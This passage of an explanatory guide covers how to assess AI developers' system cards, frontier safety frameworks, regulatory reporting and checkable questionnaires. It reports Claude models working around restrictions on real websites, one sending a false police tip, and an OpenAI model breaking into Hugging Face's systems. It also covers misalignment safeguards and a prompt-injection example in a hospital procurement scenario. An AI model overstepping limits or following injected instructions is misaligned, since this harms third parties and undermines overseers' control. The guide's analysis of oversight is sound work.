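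Publication dates also matter. Of the 248 later sources in the study of social impacts, 37 contained developers' own results. Such results may be useful to a buyer, but the public could not have used them to question the decision to release the model. Cards also change after publication. Two days after Anthropic released its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it corrected several figures that had been labeled with the wrong model. It also corrected the setting at which Fable 5 had performed best on one test. Anyone who relies on a card should keep a copy and note its date.

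### A checklist for test results

STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, turns many of these concerns into a checklist. They developed it with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version has 28 criteria for reporting benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) on chemical and biological dangers. In plainer words, the main questions are:

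| Topic | What the reader should be able to find |
|---|---|
| Threat | The danger the test concerns, the result that would rule it in or out, and a sample question |
| Design and scoring | The number and type of questions, how the testers set the grading criteria, and who or what graded the answers |
| Elicitation (how hard the testers tried to bring out the ability) | The exact model version, the safeguards that were on, and the prompts, tools and time the model had |
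| Performance | The average or best score, the number of runs, the margin of error, and results under other conditions |
| Comparison | Human experts' scores and how the testers chose the experts, or a reason for using another comparison |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, what would have changed it, how long staff had to study the results before release, and any notable disagreement |

The number of questions matters because a short test gives an imprecise score. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test of knowledge about biological weapons with only 33 questions. If a model scores 50% on a test that short, the margin of error is about 17 percentage points either way. The report gave no sample question, so readers also couldn't tell whether the test required recalling facts or planning.

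Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to that report and to the reports on o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available. On each company's best-reported test, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic 11 of 23, and Google 5 of 19. None of the three companies published a sample question, fully described its elicitation, or stated what evidence would have overturned its conclusion. The scoring took some judgment, and all three researchers had helped to write STREAM. However, they sent their assessments to the companies and considered any objections before finalising them.

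STREAM rates how well a report describes a test, not how good the test is, so a report that fully describes a useless test could still rate well. The checklist helps readers get the information they need to judge the test for themselves.

### The checklist applied to a 2026 card

Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how the answer to one STREAM question affects the others. According to MCNAIR's review of the company's judgment about the model's chemical and biological risks, Anthropic already treats Mythos 5.1 as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic therefore tests a harder question, whether the model could replace expert researchers or meaningfully speed up their work.

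This defines the threat and makes some evidence much less useful. A high score on university-level biology would add little, because Anthropic already assumes that the model can help a beginner. A low score on a task that only a few specialists can do would be more reassuring, provided the testers had tried hard to get good performance. The right human comparison also changes, because beating graduate students would not show that the model can replace leading specialists.

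The age of the tests also matters. MCNAIR believes that the newest automated test for this higher level of risk, in which the model has to design RNA sequences, first appeared in the card for Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026. Anthropic has released several models since then, so a reader can compare their scores across cards. If earlier models already scored close to the maximum, the test can't show how much further Mythos 5.1 has advanced, as may have happened with o3 and the easier virology test.

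The reader then has to establish which model each test was run on, since the card covers both Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. This check matters because Anthropic mixed up names in the June card. The reader may also want to check who ran each test. In June, two days after publication, Anthropic added a note that the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, had contributed to one of the biological evaluations.

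STREAM's questions about interpretation can be used beyond biology, and McCaslin and colleagues expect the standard to extend easily to other dangers. On alignment risk, Anthropic follows the standard by giving an overall conclusion and linking it to evidence. The summary explains why the rating rose from "very low" to "low", but that passage does not indicate what would raise it again. A reader should look for that in the August 2026 risk report that Anthropic cites. The agreement with METR is reassuring, but STREAM's questions also cover disagreements, and METR's own account is the best place to look for them.

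### Telling innocent omissions from concealment

Some information is dangerous to publish. For example, a complete test on biological weapons might help someone build a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and publish a statement from that body in the card. A company that cites security is most credible when it states what it has withheld and who has seen it. Security is a poor reason for leaving out the number of questions or the margin of error. Developers can even publish sample questions, as OpenAI did for a biological test after removing the most sensitive parts.

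Trade secrets are another legitimate reason for leaving out details, particularly about the prompts and tools that get the best performance from a model. Comparing competitors' cards helps to test whether secrecy explains an omission. For the virology test, Google published margins of error but not human scores, while Anthropic and OpenAI published human scores but not margins of error. Secrecy probably doesn't explain these omissions, since each company left out something a competitor was willing to publish. Haste or oversight is more plausible.

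It is easy to believe that a small developer lacks staff and time. Larger companies also write their reports under commercial deadlines, with contributions from many teams. But basic documentation takes little time. For an experiment, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and Liang and colleagues report that each took 40 minutes on average. A well-funded company can't plausibly blame a lack of staff for failing to describe what its model is for. Lack of staff is a more plausible reason for not running a new test, and for topics such as privacy, developers told the researchers that good methods barely exist.

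A developer that stops publishing a figure can't use these excuses as easily, because it has already shown that it can do the measurement. In the study of social impacts, reporting on environmental costs fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. One employee of a for-profit developer told Reuel and colleagues that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies "just don't report anything" to avoid looking bad. Another said the company played down bias because of the political climate. These were only two of ten interviews, but both employees described deliberate silence and were in a position to know about it. A developer can also have a good reason to drop a test, such as every new model now getting full marks, and it can explain that in a sentence.

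Often the simplest way to find out what a card leaves out is to ask the developer. When the transparency index team requested reports from companies in 2024, the companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 of the 100 items, so they were willing to share much of what had been missing. A buyer could ask whether the developer ran a particular test, on which version of the model and how many times, and why the results are not in the card. "We did not run it" is a useful answer, because developers can most easily hide bad results by staying silent when outsiders can't tell whether a test took place. A developer may have good reason to withhold the questions, the methods or even the score, but refusing to say whether the test exists is much harder to justify.

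## How to check a frontier developer's judgment of its own risks

A system card gives a developer's conclusions about one model. The developer also writes the rules for reaching those conclusions, in its frontier safety framework. The *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that at least 12 companies had published such a framework by late 2025, more than twice as many as at the start of the year.

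A reader has to check both whether the framework would catch a dangerous model in time if the company followed it, and whether the company did follow it. The two are easy to confuse because a weak framework makes compliance look good. A company that promises only to "consider" a pause can truthfully say it complied almost whatever it does, so its statement provides almost no evidence about its conduct.

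### From threshold to release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a useful example because its text is detailed and OpenAI applied it in 2026 to its most dangerous model so far. Under the framework, OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. Each has a "High" level, at which OpenAI must have strong safeguards before release, and a "Critical" level, at which it must also have them during development. A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the evidence and makes recommendations.

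| Decision | Who makes it | Wording that leaves room for judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Which dangers to track, and how capable a model must be to count | OpenAI, with the advisory group approving the analysis of each danger | High biological capability means "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice |
| Which tests to run | OpenAI; the advisory group can ask for more | Outside evaluation happens "when available and feasible" |
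| Whether the model has crossed a threshold | The advisory group | "Holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" |
| Whether the safeguards are good enough | The advisory group | They must "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Whether to release the model | The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates | Leadership can decide "without the SAG's participation" |

OpenAI's choice of dangers limits what gets tested, since the framework does not require tests for a danger that OpenAI has not listed. OpenAI tracks only risks of "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's AI safety law sets a much lower threshold for a catastrophic risk, which is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An attack that killed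 500 people would meet the Californian definition but not OpenAI's. OpenAI says its other safety measures cover many less severe harms, but those measures lack this framework's thresholds.

Some thresholds are much easier to check than others. A model reaches High for AI research if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Two honest managers could easily disagree about whether that has happened. One test for Critical is more precise. It requires progress to take a fifth as long as equivalent progress took in 2024, and the faster pace must last several months. But OpenAI could confirm this only after the acceleration had been under way for months. The framework offers an earlier warning sign, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", but that is also vague.

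The testing rules are stronger. OpenAI promises to test a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, give it the best available tools, and treat the result as a minimum estimate of what the model can do. These rules address several of the ways described earlier that a developer can get a misleadingly low score. OpenAI also sets a threshold for each automated test in advance. But the framework does not list these thresholds, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether a score was close to one or whether OpenAI has changed one.

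The advisory group can weigh other evidence, so reaching a mark does not decide the outcome by itself. This discretion is reasonable when a test is flawed, but it also lets the group explain away an unwelcome result. German loan officers had similar discretion when they judged the quality of a firm's management. A reader should therefore ask for the mark, the date the company set it, the score, and the reason for any decision that departs from the score.

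OpenAI's chief executive appoints the members of the advisory group and can reject their recommendations, though the board can reverse the chief executive's decision. OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results and its reasons for major releases. It does not promise to publish the group's recommendation, so the public might never learn that the chief executive had overruled it. Employees can ask for a summary of the recommendation, which makes them important witnesses. Only two of nine leading companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, have published a whistleblower policy, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

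Small weaknesses compound over five decisions. If a company had an independent 90% chance of getting each decision right for a dangerous model, it would get all five right only 59% of the time. Later decisions seldom correct earlier mistakes, because developers don't design safeguards for an ability that their tests missed.

### How much the frameworks promise

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) analysed what the framework obliges OpenAI to do. They sorted its provisions by strength, from those that allow an action to those that demand it. They found that the framework requests some evaluation in 3 of the 24 categories in a widely used database of AI risks, requests only research in another 3, and demands evaluation in none. The framework also allows the chief executive to skip evaluations and ignore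 safety advice.

The point about the chief executive is the most important one and comes straight from the framework. The other findings depend more on the standard that Coggins and colleagues used. Their 24 categories include inequality and environmental harm, which OpenAI never meant the framework to cover. Part of their argument that the framework requires nothing is that it is only a PDF file, a test no voluntary policy could pass. Since they wrote, Californian law has also begun requiring large developers to follow their own frameworks.

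The broadest comparison of frameworks comes from SaferAI, a French non-profit. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so companies and readers can challenge individual scores.

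The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted the practices of the top-scoring company on each criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median | All the best existing practices combined | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% | 55 |
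| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Identification: finding the risks | 16% | 47% | 31 |
| Analysis: setting limits and measuring against them | 17% | 39% | 22 |

The combined score is more useful than the median for judging what to ask of a company. Nobody yet knows how to measure some AI risks well, which may explain why even the combined score for analysis is only 39%. The governance gap is harder to excuse, because a company can appoint a senior risk officer or have internal auditors check whether staff follow the framework without any scientific breakthrough. Yet only Anthropic described a role like senior risk officer in any detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

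Stelling and colleagues scored what the companies' documents promise, so a careful company with a short document would score badly, and an 18% score does not mean that a company does only 18% of what it should. They also used a demanding standard, which co-author Siméon Campos had helped to write and which draws on industries with decades of experience. They acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But some of the gaps matter under any reasonable standard. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and without that statement nobody can tell whether the remaining risk is within the limit.

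Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have published new versions of their frameworks since the study, all in April 2026. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, graded the frameworks that were current in June, giving Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Like SaferAI, they complained that companies seldom gave numerical thresholds and had little independent oversight. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the institute's index divides frameworks into the same four parts as the SaferAI study and uses much of the same terminology.

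### Why companies weakened their promises to pause

The seven reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. WBUR reported the findings in July 2026 in *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds*.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute has long called for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. This is a good reason for caution about the grades. It matters less for the finding about pauses, which anyone can check by comparing old and new versions of the frameworks.

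Anthropic's explanation was competition. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME in February 2026 that it no longer made sense for the company to bind itself while competitors raced ahead. OpenAI makes a related argument in its framework. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, criminals can use that one, and strict safeguards at OpenAI prevent less harm. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements, but only if it

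- has rigorously confirmed what the other developer did;
- judges that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk;
- announces the change publicly;
- keeps its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

Axios printed a reply from the French company Mistral, which objected that the index penalises open models, but it printed no explanation from the four companies the finding concerned.

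The competition argument has some force, because a company that pauses alone bears all the losses and may not make anyone safer. The argument's weakness is that every company can make it equally well. If OpenAI lowers its safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer, a third company with a similar clause can point to OpenAI and do the same. Each step may add little risk relative to a world that has already become more dangerous. The most valuable of OpenAI's conditions is the requirement to announce the change, because it lets outsiders see each reduction in safeguards when it happens.

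A company may have good reason to revise its framework, such as dropping a test that no longer works or correcting a badly worded threshold. Stelling and colleagues observe that outsiders struggle to tell such revisions from weakened commitments when companies don't publish a list of changes with reasons. OpenAI's 2025 version includes such a list, which explains, for instance, that the company stopped tracking persuasion under this framework because the risk did not meet its definition of severe harm. The timing of a change also helps outsiders judge it. A company that raises a threshold shortly before one of its models would have crossed it has more to explain than a company with no such model in development.

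### Comparing promises with conduct

Studies of compliance are much rarer than studies of documents, because researchers need to know what a company did as well as what it promised. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines eight commitments that sixteen companies made to the US government, starting in 2023, on matters such as testing models before release and protecting model weights. The researchers turned the commitments into a detailed scoring scheme and looked for public evidence that each company had kept them.

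OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, while the average was a little over half. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. Like the transparency index, the study scored only what the public could see, so its results don't show how many companies left their weights exposed, only that the public had no evidence either way for most of them on one of the most important commitments.

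Researchers can study a single release in more detail. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as High for cybersecurity, a first for any of its models. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's new law by skipping safeguards that its own framework required for models rated High. These safeguards protect against misalignment, the risk that the model itself acts against its developer's intentions.

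OpenAI denied this. According to Fortune, the company said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that these safeguards were necessary only if the model could also carry out long tasks without human direction, which OpenAI calls long-range autonomy. Its tests and its internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and used substitutes. It said it was confident it had complied with the law.

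The framework's text partly supports both sides. The list of safeguards for High cybersecurity includes protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and does not mention autonomy. This favours the Midas Project, at least if OpenAI's staff used the model widely. OpenAI relies on a condition in the next column, which describes the risk of models getting past OpenAI's own controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI takes the safeguard to be meant for that risk and unnecessary when the risk is absent.

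The disagreement is narrower than it first appears, because an appendix to the framework lists a model's inability to act autonomously among the arguments OpenAI can use to show that it is protected against misalignment. The company could therefore have accepted that the requirement applied and met it with the same evidence, but it would have had to set out that evidence, along with any limitations, in a formal report on its safeguards.

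No official ruling on the allegation appears to have been published. California's attorney general, who enforces the law, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Whichever reading is right, the company itself interpreted the rule it had to follow, and outsiders learned of its interpretation when it released the model.

The Midas Project's method will work for other releases. A reader can take the version of the framework in force on the release date, find the rating the company gave the model, list everything that rating requires, and look for each item in the system card. A missing item gives the reader a specific question to ask the company, though it doesn't prove a violation.

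### Cases in which a self-assessment held up

Developers have also reported bad news about their own models. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each strengthened the safeguards on new models because their internal tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. All three treated uncertainty as a reason for caution, whereas the German banks had tended to resolve it in their own favour. The extra safeguards cost money, but much less than withholding the models would have.

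OpenAI's rating of its Astra model was a more damaging admission. The company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It had come to that conclusion the night before. Another of its unreleased models had recently broken into Hugging Face's systems, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) recounts.

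OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also put its largest planned training run on hold. Its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored. A company that privately thought the risk was small would have had little reason to accept these delays and the extra computing. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, the first it had given, in *Path to Astra* on 1 September.

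Three months later, on 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published outside evidence in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Both models took over the institute's hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never done so, which suggests the test can separate more capable models from less capable ones. The institute concluded that the result supports the Critical rating for both models. The conditions favoured the models because their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given them extra access at the start.

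This is good evidence that OpenAI did not understate the danger of these two models. It is much weaker evidence about lower ratings, because a failed attack may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. A company also has some commercial reason to disclose a high cybersecurity rating, because it advertises a powerful product to customers who want to defend their own systems. Readers most need to know whether they can trust a rating of "below High", which they cannot learn from confirmed Critical ratings.

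The Astra case also shows how much a company decides for itself even when it behaves cautiously. The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August, OpenAI suspended much of its work on Astra but let some training and testing continue under its strictest security rules. Whether this counts as a halt depends on when the Critical rating took effect and when OpenAI had specified the safeguards, and OpenAI determined both. OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August, when it already suspected that Astra had reached that level, it said the update was still to come.

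On 9 October 2026, Anthropic voluntarily disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the effects minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

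In one of these cases, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked the tip as spam, but the police called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report it "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times.

Anthropic's report makes its other statements about incidents somewhat more believable, since the company could have kept quiet about events that few outsiders would have connected to it. But Anthropic took two months to find the evidence. During that time it could have said in good faith that it knew of no such incident involving the police, and that statement would have offered little reassurance. A buyer who reads that a developer has had "no known incidents" should ask how the developer looks for them and how long it usually takes to find one. "Minimal" is also Anthropic's own judgment, and the people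 who received the false tip evidently saw the episode differently.

### What developers must now report

Three laws require parts of this process. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both impose their main duties on large developers of the most advanced models. The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic" risks, and a company can show it meets those duties by signing a Code of Practice.

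| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework | Publish it and follow it; publish reasons for major changes within 30 days | Publish it and follow it | Give it to the European AI Office |
| Reports on following it | With each new model, summarise the risk assessments, the role of outside evaluators and other steps taken under the framework | Similar reports with new models | Give the AI Office a report on each model before release, and assess at least once a year whether the company has followed its framework |
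| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Report within 72 hours | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who can check or act | The attorney general | The attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office |

The European rules come closest to a direct check on whether a company kept its promises. In the yearly assessment, a signatory must list any times it did not follow its framework and explain why. It must also bring in independent evaluators for many models, with exceptions, such as when it cannot find qualified ones. The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, and it has been able to impose fines since August 2026. The public sees much less, because most of this material goes only to the AI Office.

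California relies more on publication. SB 53 forbids a large developer to make materially false or misleading statements about how it follows its framework, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The law thus sensibly treats honest error differently from strategic reporting. However, it does not require routine audits, so the attorney general will usually depend on whistleblowers, journalists and groups such as the Midas Project to notice a problem. Developers must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which the public cannot otherwise observe.

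Many unwelcome events will fall outside the incident rules. SB 53 mainly covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways. The false tip in Philadelphia would probably not have qualified, so the public would still have depended on Anthropic's willingness to report it.

Laws that hold companies to their own commitments also give them a reason to keep those commitments vague. Stelling and colleagues note that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation but that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. So far, the laws may have improved companies' frameworks on balance, since the Future of Life Institute found that companies published fuller ones as the legal deadlines approached. A regulator could reduce the incentive to be vague by setting some of the content itself, for example by requiring companies to specify a test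 and a score for every threshold.

The companies have begun to accept more outside scrutiny than these laws require. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which four organisations would examine the company's models and safeguards from inside. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI also backs a bill in the US House of Representatives that would make such assessors compulsory. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told Rubio-Licht that evaluators alone cannot change what companies do. She wants shared standards of measurement, a way to tell outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix what the evaluators find. OpenAI's current framework includes only part of this. An outside expert's opinion goes to the Safety Advisory Group as one piece of evidence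 among others, and the chief executive can still release the model.

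## How to write questions whose answers can be checked

OpenAI and the Midas Project could disagree about the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex because OpenAI's framework partly supported both of them. Many questionnaires have the same ambiguity in nearly every line. The question writer can remove much of it before anyone answers, which is easier than arguing about the answers later.

### Rewriting a weak question

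Suppose a hospital wants to buy an AI assistant that summarises patients' records, and it asks suppliers, "Do you have a mature process for testing model safety?" Almost any supplier could sincerely answer "yes", because "safety" could mean anything from polite language to resistance to hackers, and "mature" has no agreed meaning. If the hospital later suspected that the answer was false, it would not know what evidence to look for.

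Seven changes make the answer checkable. The example uses a known weakness of AI assistants: an assistant that reads a document may follow instructions an attacker has hidden in it.

| Change | What the hospital specifies | Error it removes |
|---|---|---|
| One control | A test of whether hidden instructions can make the assistant reveal another patient's records | The supplier has some other safety test in mind |
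| One system | Version 4.2, with the settings on offer to the hospital | The supplier tested its main model but not this version |
| One date | Before release on 1 September 2026 | The supplier counts a test that it plans to do or did too late |
| An observable threshold | At least 500 attempts | The supplier calls a few minutes of trying "testing" |
| Named evidence | The test log and the number of successful attacks | The supplier relies on memory or on a written policy |
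| A named signer | Someone who has read the log | A compliance officer vouches for work they have never seen |
| "Not known" as an answer | Three options: yes, no, not known | The supplier guesses, usually in its own favour |

The question then becomes:

> Before you released version 4.2 of the assistant on 1 September 2026, did you try at least 500 times, with the settings you are offering us, to make it reveal another patient's records by hiding instructions in a document? Answer "yes", "no" or "not known". If "yes", state how many attempts succeeded and attach the test log. The person who signs this answer must have read the log.

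The number of attempts matters because a short test can miss a weakness. If none of 500 attempts succeeds, the hospital can be 95% confident that such attacks work less than 0.6% of the time. After 20 failed attempts, it could rule out only success rates above about 14%. Both figures assume that the attempts were independent and resembled real attacks, which is one reason to ask for the log.

The new wording prevents many honest errors. A supplier could still invent a log, but it could no longer claim to have misread the question, so strategic reporting is easier to recognise.

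"Not known" answers need their own scoring rule. The hospital could treat "not known" as "no" until the supplier has checked, so that ignorance of a risk isn't rewarded as it is in the Canadian questionnaire. Even then, a supplier has a reason to answer "not known", rather than "yes" in the hope that it's true, only if a false "yes" would carry a larger penalty than "not known".

The more precise a question is, the less it covers. The rewritten question deals with one kind of attack on one version, and the hospital would need another question about whether the assistant gets dosages right. The hospital should reserve questions this detailed for the failures that would hurt its patients most. People who write forms can also overlook whole subjects. *Does Cyber Insurance Promote Cyber Security Best Practice?* (Adriko and Nurse, 2024) found that insurers' application forms had too few questions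 about governance and about responding to and recovering from incidents.

### Testing whether two readers agree

Before sending out a form, its author can have two people answer it separately using the same evidence. If they disagree, suppliers will probably read the question differently too. The share of matching answers can be misleading because some would match even if both people answered at random, but Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement.

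For *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), two annotators labelled 300 records of how organisations had responded to AI incidents. They used the label "access management" as follows:

| | Second annotator used it | Second annotator did not |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator used it | 34 | 5 |
| First annotator did not | 18 | 243 |

The two annotators agreed on 277 records, or 92.3%. The first used the label for 13% of the records and the second for 17.3%. If they had applied it at random at those rates, both would have used it for 2.3% of the records and neither for 71.9%, so they would have agreed 74.2% of the time. Kappa is their agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which gives (92.3 − 74.2) / (100 − 74.2), or 0.70. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

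The two annotators agreed on 97% of the records for the label "conflict of interest protections", but kappa was only 0.17. Almost all the agreement came from 290 records where neither applied the label. At least one annotator applied it to the other ten, but both applied it to only one of them. A question that nearly every supplier answers "yes" can look reliable for the same reason.

Kappa also depends on how much weight the analyst gives to small disagreements. In *Beyond Training* (2026), two people rated seven items on a four-point scale. Kappa was 0.53 if all disagreements counted equally and 0.74 if small ones counted less. Changing one rating would have moved the 0.74 by about 0.13. Anyone who reports a kappa from a small trial should also publish the counts.

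### How well people agree about AI risk

People agree poorly when they judge AI risks in general terms. In *Farsight* (2024), seven raters assessed 895 possible harms from AI applications, with three raters per harm, and rated how strongly they agreed that "this harm is likely to happen" and "this harm is severe". Their agreement with each other was little better than chance (average kappa of 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity). Many risk assessments rely on these same two judgments.

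Legal experts with a document in front of them did better. In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) had a group of six lawyers, law graduates and law students read 120 excerpts of technical documentation for high-risk AI systems. Three of them rated each excerpt from 1 to 5 on how likely the system was to comply with one article of the EU AI Act. Their agreement was 0.65 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works with more than two raters. Marino and colleagues consider this too low for strong conclusions. For one credit-scoring system, the three ratings were 1, 5 and 5.

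Much of the disagreement came from two of the six experts, one unusually strict and the other unusually lenient. Without them, alpha would have been 0.79. A provider's result could therefore depend on which assessor it gets. A regulator could reduce this problem by having all its assessors rate the same few cases and discuss the differences.

More explicit criteria may help graders agree. In *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026), AI models graded the risks in medical answers. Agreement between them (alpha) was 0.53 to 0.71 for the four categories they could recognise from specific wording, such as a dosage, but 0.31 and 0.19 for the two that required clinical judgment. This is only modest support for writing concrete questions, because the graders were AI models and the categories differed in other ways.

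No published study appears to measure well how often people would place the same real system in the same risk category under the AI Act. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, observed 78 employees of a large company using an online tool to classify AI systems. The employees struggled with legal definitions and with whether the Act applied at all, and explanations and examples helped them. But in the first phase, 11 employees each classified their own project, so that phase shows where people get stuck but not whether two of them would classify the same system the same way. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026) compares five experts' readings of risk levels with a software tool's, but for only two systems. Regulators are therefore relying on self-classification without knowing how consistent it is, even among people who are trying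 to get it right.

### Whether answers predict later harm

A clear question is still useless if its answer is unrelated to what happens later. The best evidence on this comes from insurance. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023) matched companies' answers to a cybersecurity questionnaire with their insurance claims from November 2020 to November 2021. For each question, it divided the claim rate among companies that answered "no" by the rate among those that answered "yes". The claims included reports of incidents that led to no insured loss.

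| Control (wording shortened) | Answered "yes" | Claim rate after "no", as a multiple of the rate after "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Software enforces secure settings and restores them | 96% | 5.58 |
| Company manages administrator rights on staff computers with a dedicated tool | 35% | 2.92 |
| Company aims to fix high-severity flaws within seven days | 24% | 2.19 |
| Company sends its staff fake phishing emails at least once a year | 89% | 1.76 |

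The overall claim rate was 9.6%. If the rate was the same among companies that answered the question about secure settings, about 8% of those that answered "yes" had a claim, compared with about 45% of those that answered "no". As in the earlier example about model weights, the few admissions were much more informative than the many favourable answers.

The result is encouraging because the answers were related to claims even though companies had a reason to give flattering ones. Marsh, the group's insurance broker, describes its questionnaire as a single application that several insurers accept. However, an answer can predict claims without being true. A company that enforces secure settings on half its computers may answer "yes" too readily and still be more careful than one that admits it has no software to enforce them. Such an answer may be good enough for an insurer setting a price,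 but a regulator usually needs to know whether the control exists.

Marsh McLennan sells insurance and security advice, and it did not publish the number of companies or margins of error. It also tested each control separately, so other differences between companies could explain some of the results. For example, educational institutions were less than half as likely as manufacturers to manage administrator rights with a dedicated tool, and more of them had a claim (18.8%, compared with 7.0%). Some of the tool's apparent benefit may reflect how often criminals attack schools and universities.

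Marsh's more recent *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports a more modest result. Organisations that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a serious incident. Rehearsals fall under one of the subjects that Adriko and Nurse found application forms neglected.

Some questions also stop being useful as a control spreads. Adoption of endpoint detection, software that watches individual computers for signs of an attack, rose from 82% to 91% between the two reports, according to Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025). Adoption of multi-factor authentication was approaching 90% to 100%. When almost every company answers "yes", a buyer learns more by asking how widely the company uses the control and which version it has.

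There is less independent evidence. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of 18 studies by researchers with links to the insurer Coalition, describes a survey by Gandal and colleagues that compared firms' answers about their controls with the attacks they reported. Having six basic controls was associated with a fall from 80% to 42% in the share of firms reporting an attack. But the same firms supplied both sets of answers. The difference could be overstated if firms that exaggerate their controls also play down attacks, or understated if firms with poor monitoring miss attacks.

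*Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026) describes a study by Dingchen Ning of the University of St. Gallen that used data from a large US insurance broker. A company's questionnaire score helped to predict whether it obtained cover, but a security score from an outside vendor did not. Insurers were relying on self-assessments even though outside scores and past incidents may predict claims better. The study doesn't show that their trust in the answers was justified. No independent researcher appears to have repeated Marsh McLennan's comparison with claims.

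### Turning answers into a score

The scoring rule can change the result as much as the answers do. Suppose two AI suppliers answer questions about five controls, and the pass mark is 75%. Supplier A has four controls fully in place but lacks the fifth, so any employee can copy its model weights. Supplier B has all five in place on 80% of its systems.

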